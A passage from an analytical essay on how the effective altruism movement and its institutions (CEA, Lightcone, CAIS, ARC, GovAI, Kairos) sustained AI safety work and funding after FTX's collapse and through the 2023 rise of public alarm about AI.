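Of the 38 people who joined CEA in 2025, nine came from Effective Ventures' operations team and four from EA Funds. Excluding those transfers, CEA grew by about a quarter. Its operations team grew from 5 to 16, largely because CEA was preparing to take over work its parent organisation had done for it.

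CEA spent $21.8 million in 2025, still less than in 2023. It says that spending rose by only 0.4%, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office, neither of which it had run before. However, its earlier strategy implies that it spent about $19.2 million in 2024, which would make the increase nearer 7%. The 0.4% figure may come from corrected accounts. On either figure, engagement grew much faster than spending.

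A reader asked CEA for a longer series, since its tiers begin in 2024 and cannot show whether the movement had returned to its 2022 peak. Some arithmetic helps. A rise of 25% makes up for an earlier fall of at most 20%, so a program that had lost a tenth of its users in each of the two bad years would have been roughly back where it started. The individual programs differ a good deal:

- EA Global held its largest single conference ever in 2025.
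- The newsletter passed 60,000 subscribers for the first time in mid-2025 and had almost 64,000 early in 2026.
- The forum stopped shrinking but had not recovered. Its peak is a misleading standard, though, because the FTX scandal itself brought in readers. The manager who ran the forum until 2026 observed that drama attracts the most engagement and produces the worst discussions.

CEA thought in early 2025 that the movement might be smaller than at its peak but was larger than in 2021. If so, FTX's failure may have undone little more than the growth that FTX's money and fame had brought to effective altruism. The National Woman's Party and the peace movement shrank far more.

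For 2026 CEA set a lower target of at least 10–15% growth in each tier, to prepare for faster growth from 2027. Full-year results are not yet available. The forum's team shrank again, to about one and a half full-time staff, and stopped treating growth as its goal. Its former manager preferred a smaller, healthier forum, and was not convinced that the movement was still good at working out how to do the most good. She expected CEA's strategy to start addressing this as well from 2027.

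### What CEA preserved for AI safety

CEA's clearest contribution to AI safety was a mentoring scheme for students who organize AI safety groups at universities. CEA's Groups Team ran the scheme until 2024, when it moved to Kairos, a new organization devoted to bringing people into the field. Open Philanthropy had earlier passed its funding for effective altruist student groups to CEA, and it now announced that Kairos would fund most university AI safety groups. By July 2025 Kairos was telling effective altruist groups to apply to CEA instead. The two movements now recruited students through separate organizations, though much of the money still came from the same source.

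Kairos, whose mentoring scheme came from CEA, soon had more to spend than CEA did. It raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years (Kairos 2026), or about $25 million a year, compared with CEA's $21.8 million in 2025. Its program for student organizers had grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100, and it knew of about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after using one of its programs.

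This resembles an offshoot replacing its parent movement, except that the parent is growing too. It is also some evidence that CEA helped AI safety through the hostile period, since the mentoring scheme already existed and was ready to expand when money became available. But another group could probably have started a similar scheme within about a year, and CEA cannot take credit for the recent demand. Applications to Kairos's research mentoring program rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said they applied because of recent events in AI, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

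The best evidence on individual recruits comes from EA Netherlands, a national group whose main funder is CEA. It describes a mathematics graduate who found an internship through a chat group connected to its network and then got a job as an AI safety researcher. He said he probably would not have changed careers without its community and shared office in Amsterdam. A computer science graduate started in a local AI safety group that EA Netherlands had helped to set up, then went on to a national retreat, a policy fellowship and a research job. In both cases, knowing people already in the field seems to have mattered more than learning about the movement's principles.

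EA Netherlands chose these stories for an application to renew its funding, and says they are not representative. Its three AI safety co-working days drew 44 people in total, only 9% of them new to effective altruism. It concluded that the days helped existing members coordinate but did little to bring in others. Helping existing members coordinate is close to what an abeyance structure is supposed to do, but it would be more valuable in a lean year than in 2025, when the field had money and plenty of applicants.

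Norms are harder to trace than recruits. MacAskill argues that effective altruists are unusually useful in AI safety because they look for important work that nobody else is doing and will make personal sacrifices for it. He cites Caleb Parikh's list of well-known people in the field who had posted or commented on the movement's forum, including Neel Nanda, Beth Barnes, Buck Shlegeris and Ajeya Cotra. Posting on a forum is weak evidence of influence. Most of those listed were also established before FTX failed, so the list mainly reflects what the movement had contributed by 2022 and is little evidence of what CEA did afterward.

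### Does AI safety still need the movement?

In 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI, which it now considered the most important problem. Its career advice had covered many causes, and for years it had been one of the main routes into effective altruism. CEA responded to the same situation by taking a principles-first approach instead, continuing to promote the method that had led many people to focus on AI.

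MacAskill reports meeting AI safety workers, particularly around Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, who regarded effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that would fade, and did not mind. They acknowledged that it had helped them see the importance of AI perhaps ten years before everyone else. Once they had found the problem, they could work on it without the movement's habit of comparing causes.

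MacAskill answered in an essay on the forum that year that AI safety does not cover everything that matters about advanced AI. He wanted effective altruists to help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as an expert. That would include asking whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, how they should behave, and how to stop a small group from using them to seize power. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists might work on these newer problems at first, and perhaps 30% or more later, while others worked on poverty, animals, pandemics and AI safety.

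MacAskill thinks these subjects need the movement more than mainstream AI safety does. AI safety has fellowships and well-paid jobs, and some employers might offer a new technical researcher about $1 million a year, including shares. Someone who wants to work on the rights of AI systems has far fewer options. MacAskill therefore concedes a good deal to the people at Constellation. Effective altruism may have sheltered AI safety during a difficult period, but by 2025 much of the field could support itself, and the movement might be most useful sheltering younger fields.

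MacAskill's essay also criticized the movement's caution since FTX. He complained of a "PR mentality" in which people asked what would help the brand before asking what was true, and thought it had left online discussion mostly lifeless. CEA's results give this criticism some support. CEA says public opinion of effective altruism seems to have stabilized, but that its own efforts probably had nothing to do with it. One reader thought MacAskill was too gloomy, arguing that movements have quiet periods between new ideas and that effective altruists were meanwhile doing a great deal of practical good for poor people and animals.

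The dispute has its most practical effect at universities, where AI safety groups have often displaced effective altruist ones. MacAskill thought this had probably gone too far. A typical member is about 20 and might need three years to become useful, so someone who joined in 2025 would start contributing around 2028, possibly too late for the most urgent safety work, though the newer problems could still matter then. He acknowledged the good counterargument that AI safety was booming and student groups should take advantage of it.

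Kairos's experience since then favors AI safety groups. It used to think its best participants needed one to three years to have an impact, but in 2026 it changed its estimate to five to nine months because people were leaving courses and jobs to start sooner. The estimate covers only its most promising participants, roughly the top tenth in one program and the top third in another, and Kairos wants to recruit more students. But if the estimate is roughly right, a student who joins an AI safety group can be working in the field before graduating, and the three-year delay is a much weaker reason to send students to effective altruist groups instead.

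## AI safety organizations that lost FTX money

Several AI safety organizations were relying on FTX money in late 2022. The FTX Future Fund's public list of grants, copied in *ftx grants*, had 112 entries in July 2022. It gives the amounts the fund promised, which are not always what grantees received. The list is also incomplete, since the fund reported in its mid-2022 update that it had made 262 grants and investments by mid-June. Two large recipients, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), are missing from the list.

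Most of the AI grants were small. Regrantors had given about $11 million to AI work by June, but nearly half of that was a single $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit. The other 59 grants averaged about $100,000.

The table covers nine of the largest recipients. Deciding which grants count as AI safety takes some judgment. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, runs forums and a conference center that people in the field use, and the Legal Priorities Project studied legal questions about the long-term future before it turned to AI.

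| Recipient | From FTX | What happened to the money | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million received | FTX's estate sought records in 2023; outcome unclear | Operating |
| Ought | $5 million promised | Not known | Elicit became a separate company in 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million received | Settled with the estate for $1.7 million | Operating on a smaller budget than in 2022 |
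| Cornell University (Lionel Levine) | $1.5 million promised | Not known | A professor's research group |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million received | Returned in 2024, less expenses | Operating |
| Legal Priorities Project | $1.18 million promised | Not known | Operating as the Institute for Law & AI |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million promised | Not known | Operating |
| UC Berkeley (Anca Dragan) | $800,000 promised | Not known | A professor's research group |
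| UC Berkeley (Sergey Levine) | $600,000 promised | Not known | A professor's research group |

Only the six independent organizations provide much evidence about survival, because a professor's group doesn't close when one grant fails. None of the six is known to have closed, although Ought's main project left to become a company. But six is a very small sample. Among the larger American peace groups, 14% closed between 1988 and 1992. If the six had faced the same risk, there would still have been about a 40% chance of all of them surviving.

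The sample is also biased toward survivors, because other donors were most likely to know and want to fund large grantees. The Future Fund's staff expected that most of the best grants they had found themselves would have been funded anyway. If they were right, some of these organizations would have survived without special effort by a committed core. Lightcone's grant was one that staff had found themselves, yet Lightcone nearly ran out of money more than once.

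### How Lightcone stayed open

Lightcone received payments from FTX between March and October 2022, mostly for LessWrong and shared offices in Berkeley. It was also buying a $16.5 million hotel in Berkeley, which it renovated for about $6 million and opened as a conference center called Lighthaven. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, writes in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven but had encouraged him to expand aggressively.

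The hotel purchase went through on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Habryka wrote in comments on the EA Forum that by then Lightcone had spent its FTX grants or committed them in contracts. It ran out of money after paying for the renovation in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. An escrow deposit for the hotel was due to go back to an FTX company just as FTX collapsed, and the escrow agent could not find anyone there to take it.

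Lightcone closed its shared offices in early 2023, only partly to save money. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* quotes Habryka's explanation that the offices made sense only if the effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this before FTX failed and doubted it much more afterward. In Taylor's theory, a core keeps its meeting places going because its members still believe in the group, but Habryka, a member of the core, closed one partly because he had stopped believing in it.

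FTX's estate tried to contact Lightcone during 2023. Habryka left some of the letters unanswered while he interviewed bankruptcy lawyers. He recalled that they all told him to wait, advice he later called "kind of a mistake." Lightcone offered to settle for a large share of its remaining assets, but the estate refused and sued. According to an article copied on Longterm Wiki, the estate demanded $5 million that it said had helped pay for the hotel.

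Habryka had already asked his two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing bills. Effective Ventures had less trouble finding money. When its American charity settled with the estate, Habryka guessed in *Habryka's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was paying the settlement. Someone replied only that the charity had secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute.

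Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million, a little under half of what FTX had given it, and spent about another 15% on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organization put up the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would withhold half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The arrangement kept Lightcone open but halved its most reliable source of income for years.

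Then Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone in 2024. By Habryka's rough reckoning, two-thirds of the funding Lightcone had in 2022 was gone and another sixth was going toward the FTX debt, which left one-sixth. Its budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million. Several things helped it through:

- The cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and other individuals gave smaller amounts.
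- Staff took pay cuts averaging about half for six to eight months. Habryka gave up his whole salary and donated about $300,000.
- Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million from events in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025, when it nearly covered its own costs, including $1 million in annual mortgage interest.

Lighthaven's largest customer was MATS, a research training program that Open Philanthropy had funded since 2019. MATS paid about $1.2 million in 2025. Good Ventures would not fund Lightcone, but a program built partly with its money was renting rooms at Lighthaven. Lightcone had earlier given MATS free office space, so the two organizations, both part of the same network, helped sustain each other regardless of what their donors thought of that network.

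Lightcone was still fragile at the end of 2025, and Habryka expected to close it if he could not raise at least $1.4 million for the following year. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* lists $1,457,155 raised toward a goal of $2 million. Lightcone also raised money through Manifund, where one donor remarked that it had a harder time than most getting funding from "the usual suspects." By 2026 it was handling other people's grants again. Survival and Flourishing Fund records list it as the host charity for a $100,000 grant to GD Research, and Lightcone Commons was expected to grant far more.

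The core that rescued Lightcone was narrower than the list of effective altruist institutions would suggest. Tallinn and a few other individuals paid for most of the rescue, while the movement's biggest funder refused to help with the settlement and later withdrew.

### The Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center

CAIS does research on AI risks and trains researchers. FTX paid it $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The Future Fund's list separately includes one of its training programs, ML Safety Scholars, with $490,000 to teach up to 100 students over nine weeks. On 25 October 2023, FTX's new managers asked the bankruptcy court to help them get records of the payments. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that CAIS had turned down their earlier requests.

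CAIS was therefore still operating a year after the collapse, while facing a possible claim for several million dollars. It is unclear how the dispute ended or how large a gap the loss left in its budget. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* records $1 million from Tallinn through SFF in 2024, and Open Philanthropy was also a funder. Both donors were in the field before FTX, which fits the idea of a core. But the 2024 grant came too late to have helped CAIS through the winter of 2022.

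The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, had received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside. It returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs.

ARC could do this because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy gave it exactly $1.25 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* dates the grant to November 2022. Open Philanthropy did not describe the grant as a replacement, but the amount and timing make that the most likely explanation. If so, it is the clearest case of an older funder directly replacing FTX's funding.

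ARC acknowledged that the decision would be harder for groups that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. Lightcone was in that position. The difference between the two came mostly from how much money each still had on 11 November 2022, which had little to do with ARC's loyalty to the cause.

Other nonprofits also paid FTX's estate. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, reported on its blog that it had returned all its FTX money. *FTX examiner report*, a forum post about an official review of the bankruptcy, notes that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. The estate's lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest gifts would probably cost more than it brought in, but many people with grants under $50,000 had already received letters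 asking for the money back.

### The smaller grantees

If FTX's failure closed any AI safety projects, most were probably small. The Future Fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors found. Other funders may not have known about them either. One student's summer research could also end without anybody recording it as a closure.

Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with their next career steps. This figure excludes its grants to organizations affected by the collapse, which it lists separately. By mid-June 2022, the Future Fund had spent about $2 million on all its grants under $50,000, in every field. So $753,162 was enough to support a fair number of junior people for some months, although it is not clear how many stayed in AI safety.

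Apart Research began with a $95,000 regrant from the Future Fund to create a platform for sharing research ideas and bringing people into AI safety. It outlasted FTX by more than two years, then announced that its funding would end in June 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that Apart raised $135,000 through Manifund, including $100,000 that the AI researcher Richard Ngo directed to it. Gavin Leech, who also directed some money to Apart, compared it with four other groups that introduce people to the field: BlueDot Impact, Non-trivial, AI Safety Camp and aisafety.info. He wrote that three of the four were also struggling to get institutional funding. The Future Fund had granted $1 million to Non-trivial and $290,000 to AI Safety Camp.

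These groups were short of funds even though the field's total funding had grown a great deal by then. Grantmakers had limited time and particular tastes, and the small groups depended on one of them taking an interest.

Apart's rescue also shows that regranting, the Future Fund's main experiment, continued after the fund closed. The Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors and set aside more than $100 million for them in 2022, while Manifund's program has 22 regrantors and $5.1 million in total. The movement thus preserved the method at a much smaller scale. But more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants by June 2022, so the actual decline may be smaller than the difference between these figures.

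### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The field's best-known loss, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, closed on 16 April 2024 for reasons that had little to do with FTX. Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and researchers there developed many of the arguments behind longtermism and concern about advanced AI. Its relations with the university's philosophy faculty deteriorated, and in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

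Donors might well have paid to keep the institute open, but it wasn't allowed to ask them. It had relied on Oxford for prestige and legal standing, which gave the university the power to close it. Kim's environmental groups faced a similar danger when they joined larger organizations. The institute's closure is therefore poor evidence that effective altruism lacked resources, though it does show that wealthy and loyal donors could not protect everything in the field.

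FTX did make the institute harder to replace. Habryka wanted to build an "FHI of the West" at Lighthaven, where researchers could again work together on broad questions about humanity's future. The lawsuit made Lightcone a bad place to start anything new, so he put the plan aside until the case was over. Some similar work continued elsewhere in the meantime. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five of Manifund's regrantors in February 2026.

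An EA Forum reader reported cuts at ALLFED and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and wrote that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had shrunk too. All three work on a wider range of catastrophes than AI, so their cuts are weak evidence about AI safety.

### Keeping people in the field

An organization can survive while its people leave, and people can stay in a field after their organization closes. The most useful evidence on how people got into AI safety comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. It questioned people it thought were doing good work in its priority areas, such as AI safety, and asked them to choose the four influences that had mattered most. Habryka published some of the results, rounded to the nearest five mentions:

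| Influence | Mentions |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| Other writing on LessWrong | 40 |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 |

Effective altruist institutions rank well above the others in the survey, and most were still running in 2026. This supports the claim that a recognizable core had supplied the field with people. But Open Philanthropy chose the respondents, so people from its network were probably overrepresented. Most respondents had also probably entered the field before FTX failed, so the survey can't show whether the same institutions were as important afterward.

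MATS, which matches new researchers with experienced mentors, is the best example of a program that kept growing through the hostile period. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MATS, of $250,000, in 2019, when the program was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. MATS later grew to around 100 fellows per cohort, with several cohorts a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

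That figure probably overstates what the program achieved. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so a cohort of 100 implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applications. Many of those admitted would have been strong candidates for AI safety jobs anyway. Still, MATS could expand quickly when demand rose because it already had mentors, a curriculum and a funder. The same was true of BlueDot Impact's courses, and Kairos's $50 million grant in 2026 extended this kind of support to students at an earlier stage.

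Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. For each count, he listed organizations, estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety, and added up the results. The number doing technical research rose from about 300 to about 600, so policy and other non-technical work grew faster.

These totals are rough because they depend on which company researchers count as working on safety, and because a list of organizations will miss many people who work alone or in universities. Some of the growth came from government institutes and AI companies, which did not need effective altruist donors to pay their staff. The counts also cover only two dates, so they do not show whether the field shrank in 2023 before it grew. But counting errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase of 700 people, and the National Woman's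 Party and the peace groups did not grow comparably during their own hostile periods.

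## Public alarm about AI in 2023 as a rival explanation

Rising demand from outside effective altruism may explain why AI safety work grew during the movement's worst years. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later. Within a year, governments were discussing dangers that had previously worried mainly specialists. The National Woman's Party in 1947 and the peace groups in 1988 had no similar surge in outside demand. If outside demand was enough to sustain the work, AI safety did not need an abeyance structure.

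| Date | Effective altruism | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2022 | FTX fails; the British charity regulator opens its inquiry into Effective Ventures | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February–March 2023 | FTX's new managers ask recipients to return donations by 28 February | More than 1,000 people call for a pause in AI development |
| April–May 2023 | Lightcone Infrastructure is out of money | Britain commits £100 million to an AI taskforce; AI company heads sign a statement on extinction |
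| November 2023 | A jury convicts Bankman-Fried; OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, and the press blames effective altruism | 28 countries attend a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park |

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute then organized a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it, including Elon Musk. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign. The institute did not need rescuing after FTX collapsed because it had received a large cryptocurrency gift in 2021.

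On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that the company leaders did sign. Its single sentence called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said he had kept the statement short so that scientists who disagreed about the main risks and the best remedies could all sign.

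The British government had committed £100 million to an AI taskforce on 24 April. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, mainly promised national AI capabilities and pilot projects in public services, with safety as one aim among several. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the taskforce's main job was to test the most advanced models for dangers.

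The extinction statement may have contributed to this change. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting in May at which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei why they had signed it. He also got them to agree to give his government early access to new models. TIME places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June, so it would have taken place several days before CAIS published the statement. Sunak may have seen the statement early, or TIME's two sources may have misremembered the order of events.

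The summit took place on 1 and 2 November, and a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on the second day. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks, and that nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce, which the government then made permanent as the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

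The British government promised its taskforce £100 million, or about $127 million. That was more than the roughly $80 million the three main philanthropic funders spent on AI safety in 2023, though the taskforce's money had to last more than a year.

### Three tests

The two explanations predict different things about when support recovered, where it came from, and whether outside jobs replaced the ones effective altruist donors funded. These predictions are inferred from the explanations and do not come from Taylor.

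| Test | Finding that would favor a core | Finding that would favor outside demand |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Grants and hiring recover before the spring of 2023 | They recover only after it |
| Source | People and groups that the core had already supported start and staff the new bodies | Governments and companies pay, and recruit people with no tie to the core |
| Substitution | Outside jobs add to those the core pays for, or go to people it trained | Outside jobs take over as those the core pays for disappear |

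### Did support recover before the alarm?

Open Philanthropy ended its pause on most new longtermist grants around the new year, about three months before the pause letter. Its grants to CAIS, which had lost FTX as a donor and might have had to return what FTX had already paid it, show how early it acted. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, the month FTX failed. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records another $1.43 million in February, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records $4.03 million in April. CAIS therefore received about $10.6 million from one older funder before it published the statement.

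Open Philanthropy may have decided on the November grant before FTX collapsed, but the other two grants came later and are good evidence that the core supported AI safety before there was much outside demand. ChatGPT was already out by then, however, and may have made grantmakers more worried. When Holden Karnofsky described how the foundation chose its new standard for grants, he discussed its reduced capital and the gap FTX left, and did not mention public interest in AI.

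Most of the growth came after the spring. In June 2023 Britain's technology department employed one researcher on advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had put his PhD on hold to join. The department had 23 technical AI safety researchers by February 2024, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported more than 30 that May. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy and trains people to work on it, also expanded. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) says its three-month fellowships took 12 people in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 37 in 2024.

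The timing therefore suggests that the core sustained the work for about the first six months, and that outside demand drove much of the later growth. Public alarm does not explain everything after those first months, though. The alarm of 2023 quickly brought in government money but had much less immediate effect on philanthropy. Few new donors had appeared by mid-2026, and Open Philanthropy's spending on technical research did not triple until 2025.

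### Who organized the statement and staffed the institute?

The organizers of the extinction statement had close ties to the core. CAIS had depended on FTX and Open Philanthropy for large grants. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the statement, had also received effective altruist money. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), a critical Byline Times investigation, put the amount at about $2.3 million. A sum that large probably paid for research, not just Krueger himself.

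CAIS told readers of the EA Forum that it hoped to make it more respectable to discuss extinction risk. Its statement succeeded because of who signed it, and the signatories' authority came mostly from outside CAIS. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for example, were already two of the most eminent scientists in AI. CAIS's role was to organize their alarm. If CAIS had closed in the winter of 2022, somebody else might have written a similar statement later, but perhaps not in time to influence Sunak's taskforce.

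Open Philanthropy stopped funding CAIS soon after this success. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) records a last grant of $1.87 million, meant to cover about a year of operations, but gives no reason for ending the funding. Taylor's theory would predict that a core would keep supporting a group that had just done so much for the cause.

The new British institute drew on the core for staff and partners. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's (2023) first progress report, Hogarth wrote that its early staff had experience from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, CAIS, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy had funded the last three. By the end of October the taskforce had eleven partner organizations, at least four of which had Open Philanthropy money: CAIS, Redwood, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team and RAND. RAND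 is a defense think tank dating from the 1940s and did not need effective altruists to survive. Other partners, such as Faculty and Trail of Bits, are ordinary companies.

GovAI's connection was even closer. It was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that regulators were investigating while GovAI advised British officials on AI. GovAI wrote memos for the officials and lent staff to the technology department. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI at Oxford, joined the taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023 and became the institute's chief technology officer, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*.

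But the institute's other research leaders mostly came by different routes. By February 2024 it had announced six researchers for senior or advisory research roles:

- Krueger and Leung had clear ties to effective altruist institutions.
- Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield were Oxford academics.
- Geoffrey Irving had led a safety team at Google DeepMind.
- Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, which worked on AI's social harms.

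Krueger and Chowdhury had left these roles by February. The taskforce's director came from the prime minister's office, and its advisory board included the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency. A government could have built a testing institute without effective altruists, although it would have lost some useful people and partners.

Even for the people with ties to the core, it is hard to tell how much the core contributed. Like the National Woman's Party members who helped found NOW, Krueger might have done the same work without effective altruist grants. Leung is a better example of the core's influence, because she helped build one of its institutions before she went to OpenAI and then the government.

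Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, gives the core much more credit. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he argues that progress such as the international network of AI safety institutes came from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. He thinks public argument was a small part of what was needed. Muehlhauser was defending his own employer's approach, but the Frontier AI Taskforce's (2023) second progress report gives his view some support. In it, Hogarth wrote that he had met AI researchers near San Francisco who, without his knowledge, had been urging others to join. He did not say whether these researchers were effective altruists.

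### Jobs in government and companies

Public alarm created jobs faster than institutions could find people to fill them. Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join the government was his team's hardest problem, since it could not match AI companies' salaries. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, reported a similar shortage of people who understood AI policy. Garfinkel has an interest in reporting a shortage because GovAI trains such people, but Hogarth was describing it as an employer.

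This shortage is the best argument for the core, because governments can announce £100 million in a day, but a researcher or policy expert takes years to train. The core had begun paying for training long before ChatGPT. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's spending on a pipeline of AI safety talent at nearly half a billion dollars by July 2023. That is well above the estimated $290 million for all its AI safety grants through 2022, so the newspaper probably used a broader definition.

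GovAI shows where some of these people went. Its former fellows took jobs at the British institute, RAND, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Three experienced staff members also left in little more than a year, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke for Anthropic and Lennart Heim for RAND. Heim had started as a fellow with limited experience and become a well-known expert on regulating AI hardware within two years. GovAI still grew to 25 people by May 2024, and Open Philanthropy was about to cover most of its costs for two more years.

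Outside jobs do not seem to have replaced the jobs that effective altruist donors paid for, at least in the organizations with good records, since both kinds grew. Some government jobs in Washington also depended on these donors, because Open Philanthropy funded salaries for fellows who worked on AI in federal departments and congressional committees. AI companies were less independent of these donors than they looked, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

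If those donors had left in November 2022, however, companies that already had safety teams could have hired some of the researchers who lost their funding. Companies could not easily replace the independent groups that tested their models, because they would be "marking their own homework", in the words of the taskforce's first report. The British government could do that testing, but it did not have a real research team until the late summer of 2023. The period when independent AI safety groups most needed the core therefore lasted about nine months.

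A small nonprofit can close within nine months, and Lightcone nearly did, but nine months is very short for a period of abeyance. The National Woman's Party had to wait about fifteen years after 1945, by which time many of its leaders were old. Most AI safety researchers were young, and the field had little time to lose people or expertise in its methods.

The large number of new jobs may also have weakened the movement that supplied people to fill them. A GovAI fellow who joined the British institute could keep working on AI risk without ever attending another effective altruist conference. For the movement, this may be absorption, even though AI safety gained from it. Johsua's wider reading of abeyance would include the institute only if the people who moved there kept their ties and aims. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* records further moves to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British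 institute, so the flow of people continued, but it is unclear from these moves whether those people still thought of themselves as effective altruists.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned within a week, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that both had worked in the effective altruism movement, whose reputation FTX had badly damaged.

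McCauley sat on the British board that oversaw the Centre for Effective Altruism, and both women were on GovAI's board, according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. An OpenAI spokesman had said that none of the company's directors were effective altruists. The press still connected the crisis with the movement, and Fortune (2023) compared OpenAI with Bankman-Fried's company.

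Accounts disagree about whether the dismissal was about AI safety. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* quotes Toner's explanation that it concerned the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company". The Daily Beast article's title attributes it to fear of AI. The true reason may not have mattered much for the movement's reputation, because effective altruism now had a second famous scandal just after the first had ended in a conviction.

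No survey separates the damage from that of FTX, and CEA's engagement figures for 2023 and 2024 do not either.

The crisis seriously weakened AI safety's influence at OpenAI, one of the most important AI companies. Toner and McCauley could no longer oversee it, and several of its safety staff left in 2024. But jobs and money elsewhere held up. Irving joined the British institute after the crisis, and its research team's combined experience, by Hogarth's count, rose from 150 years in November to 168 in January. The team had grown much faster before the summit, adding 100 years of experience in seven weeks, but Hogarth explained that it had used the time since to consolidate. Nothing suggests that recruits stayed away because of OpenAI.

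### When politics turned against AI safety

AI safety faced a hostile political climate only after effective altruism had begun to recover. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, the journalist David Meyer (2025) treated the change as a retreat from the subject. In the United States, Fortune (2025) reported that the investor David Sacks, a supporter of light regulation, had accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide campaign of fear about AI. The next spring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described well-funded political groups that called the AI safety community "doomers". Their backers included Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump.

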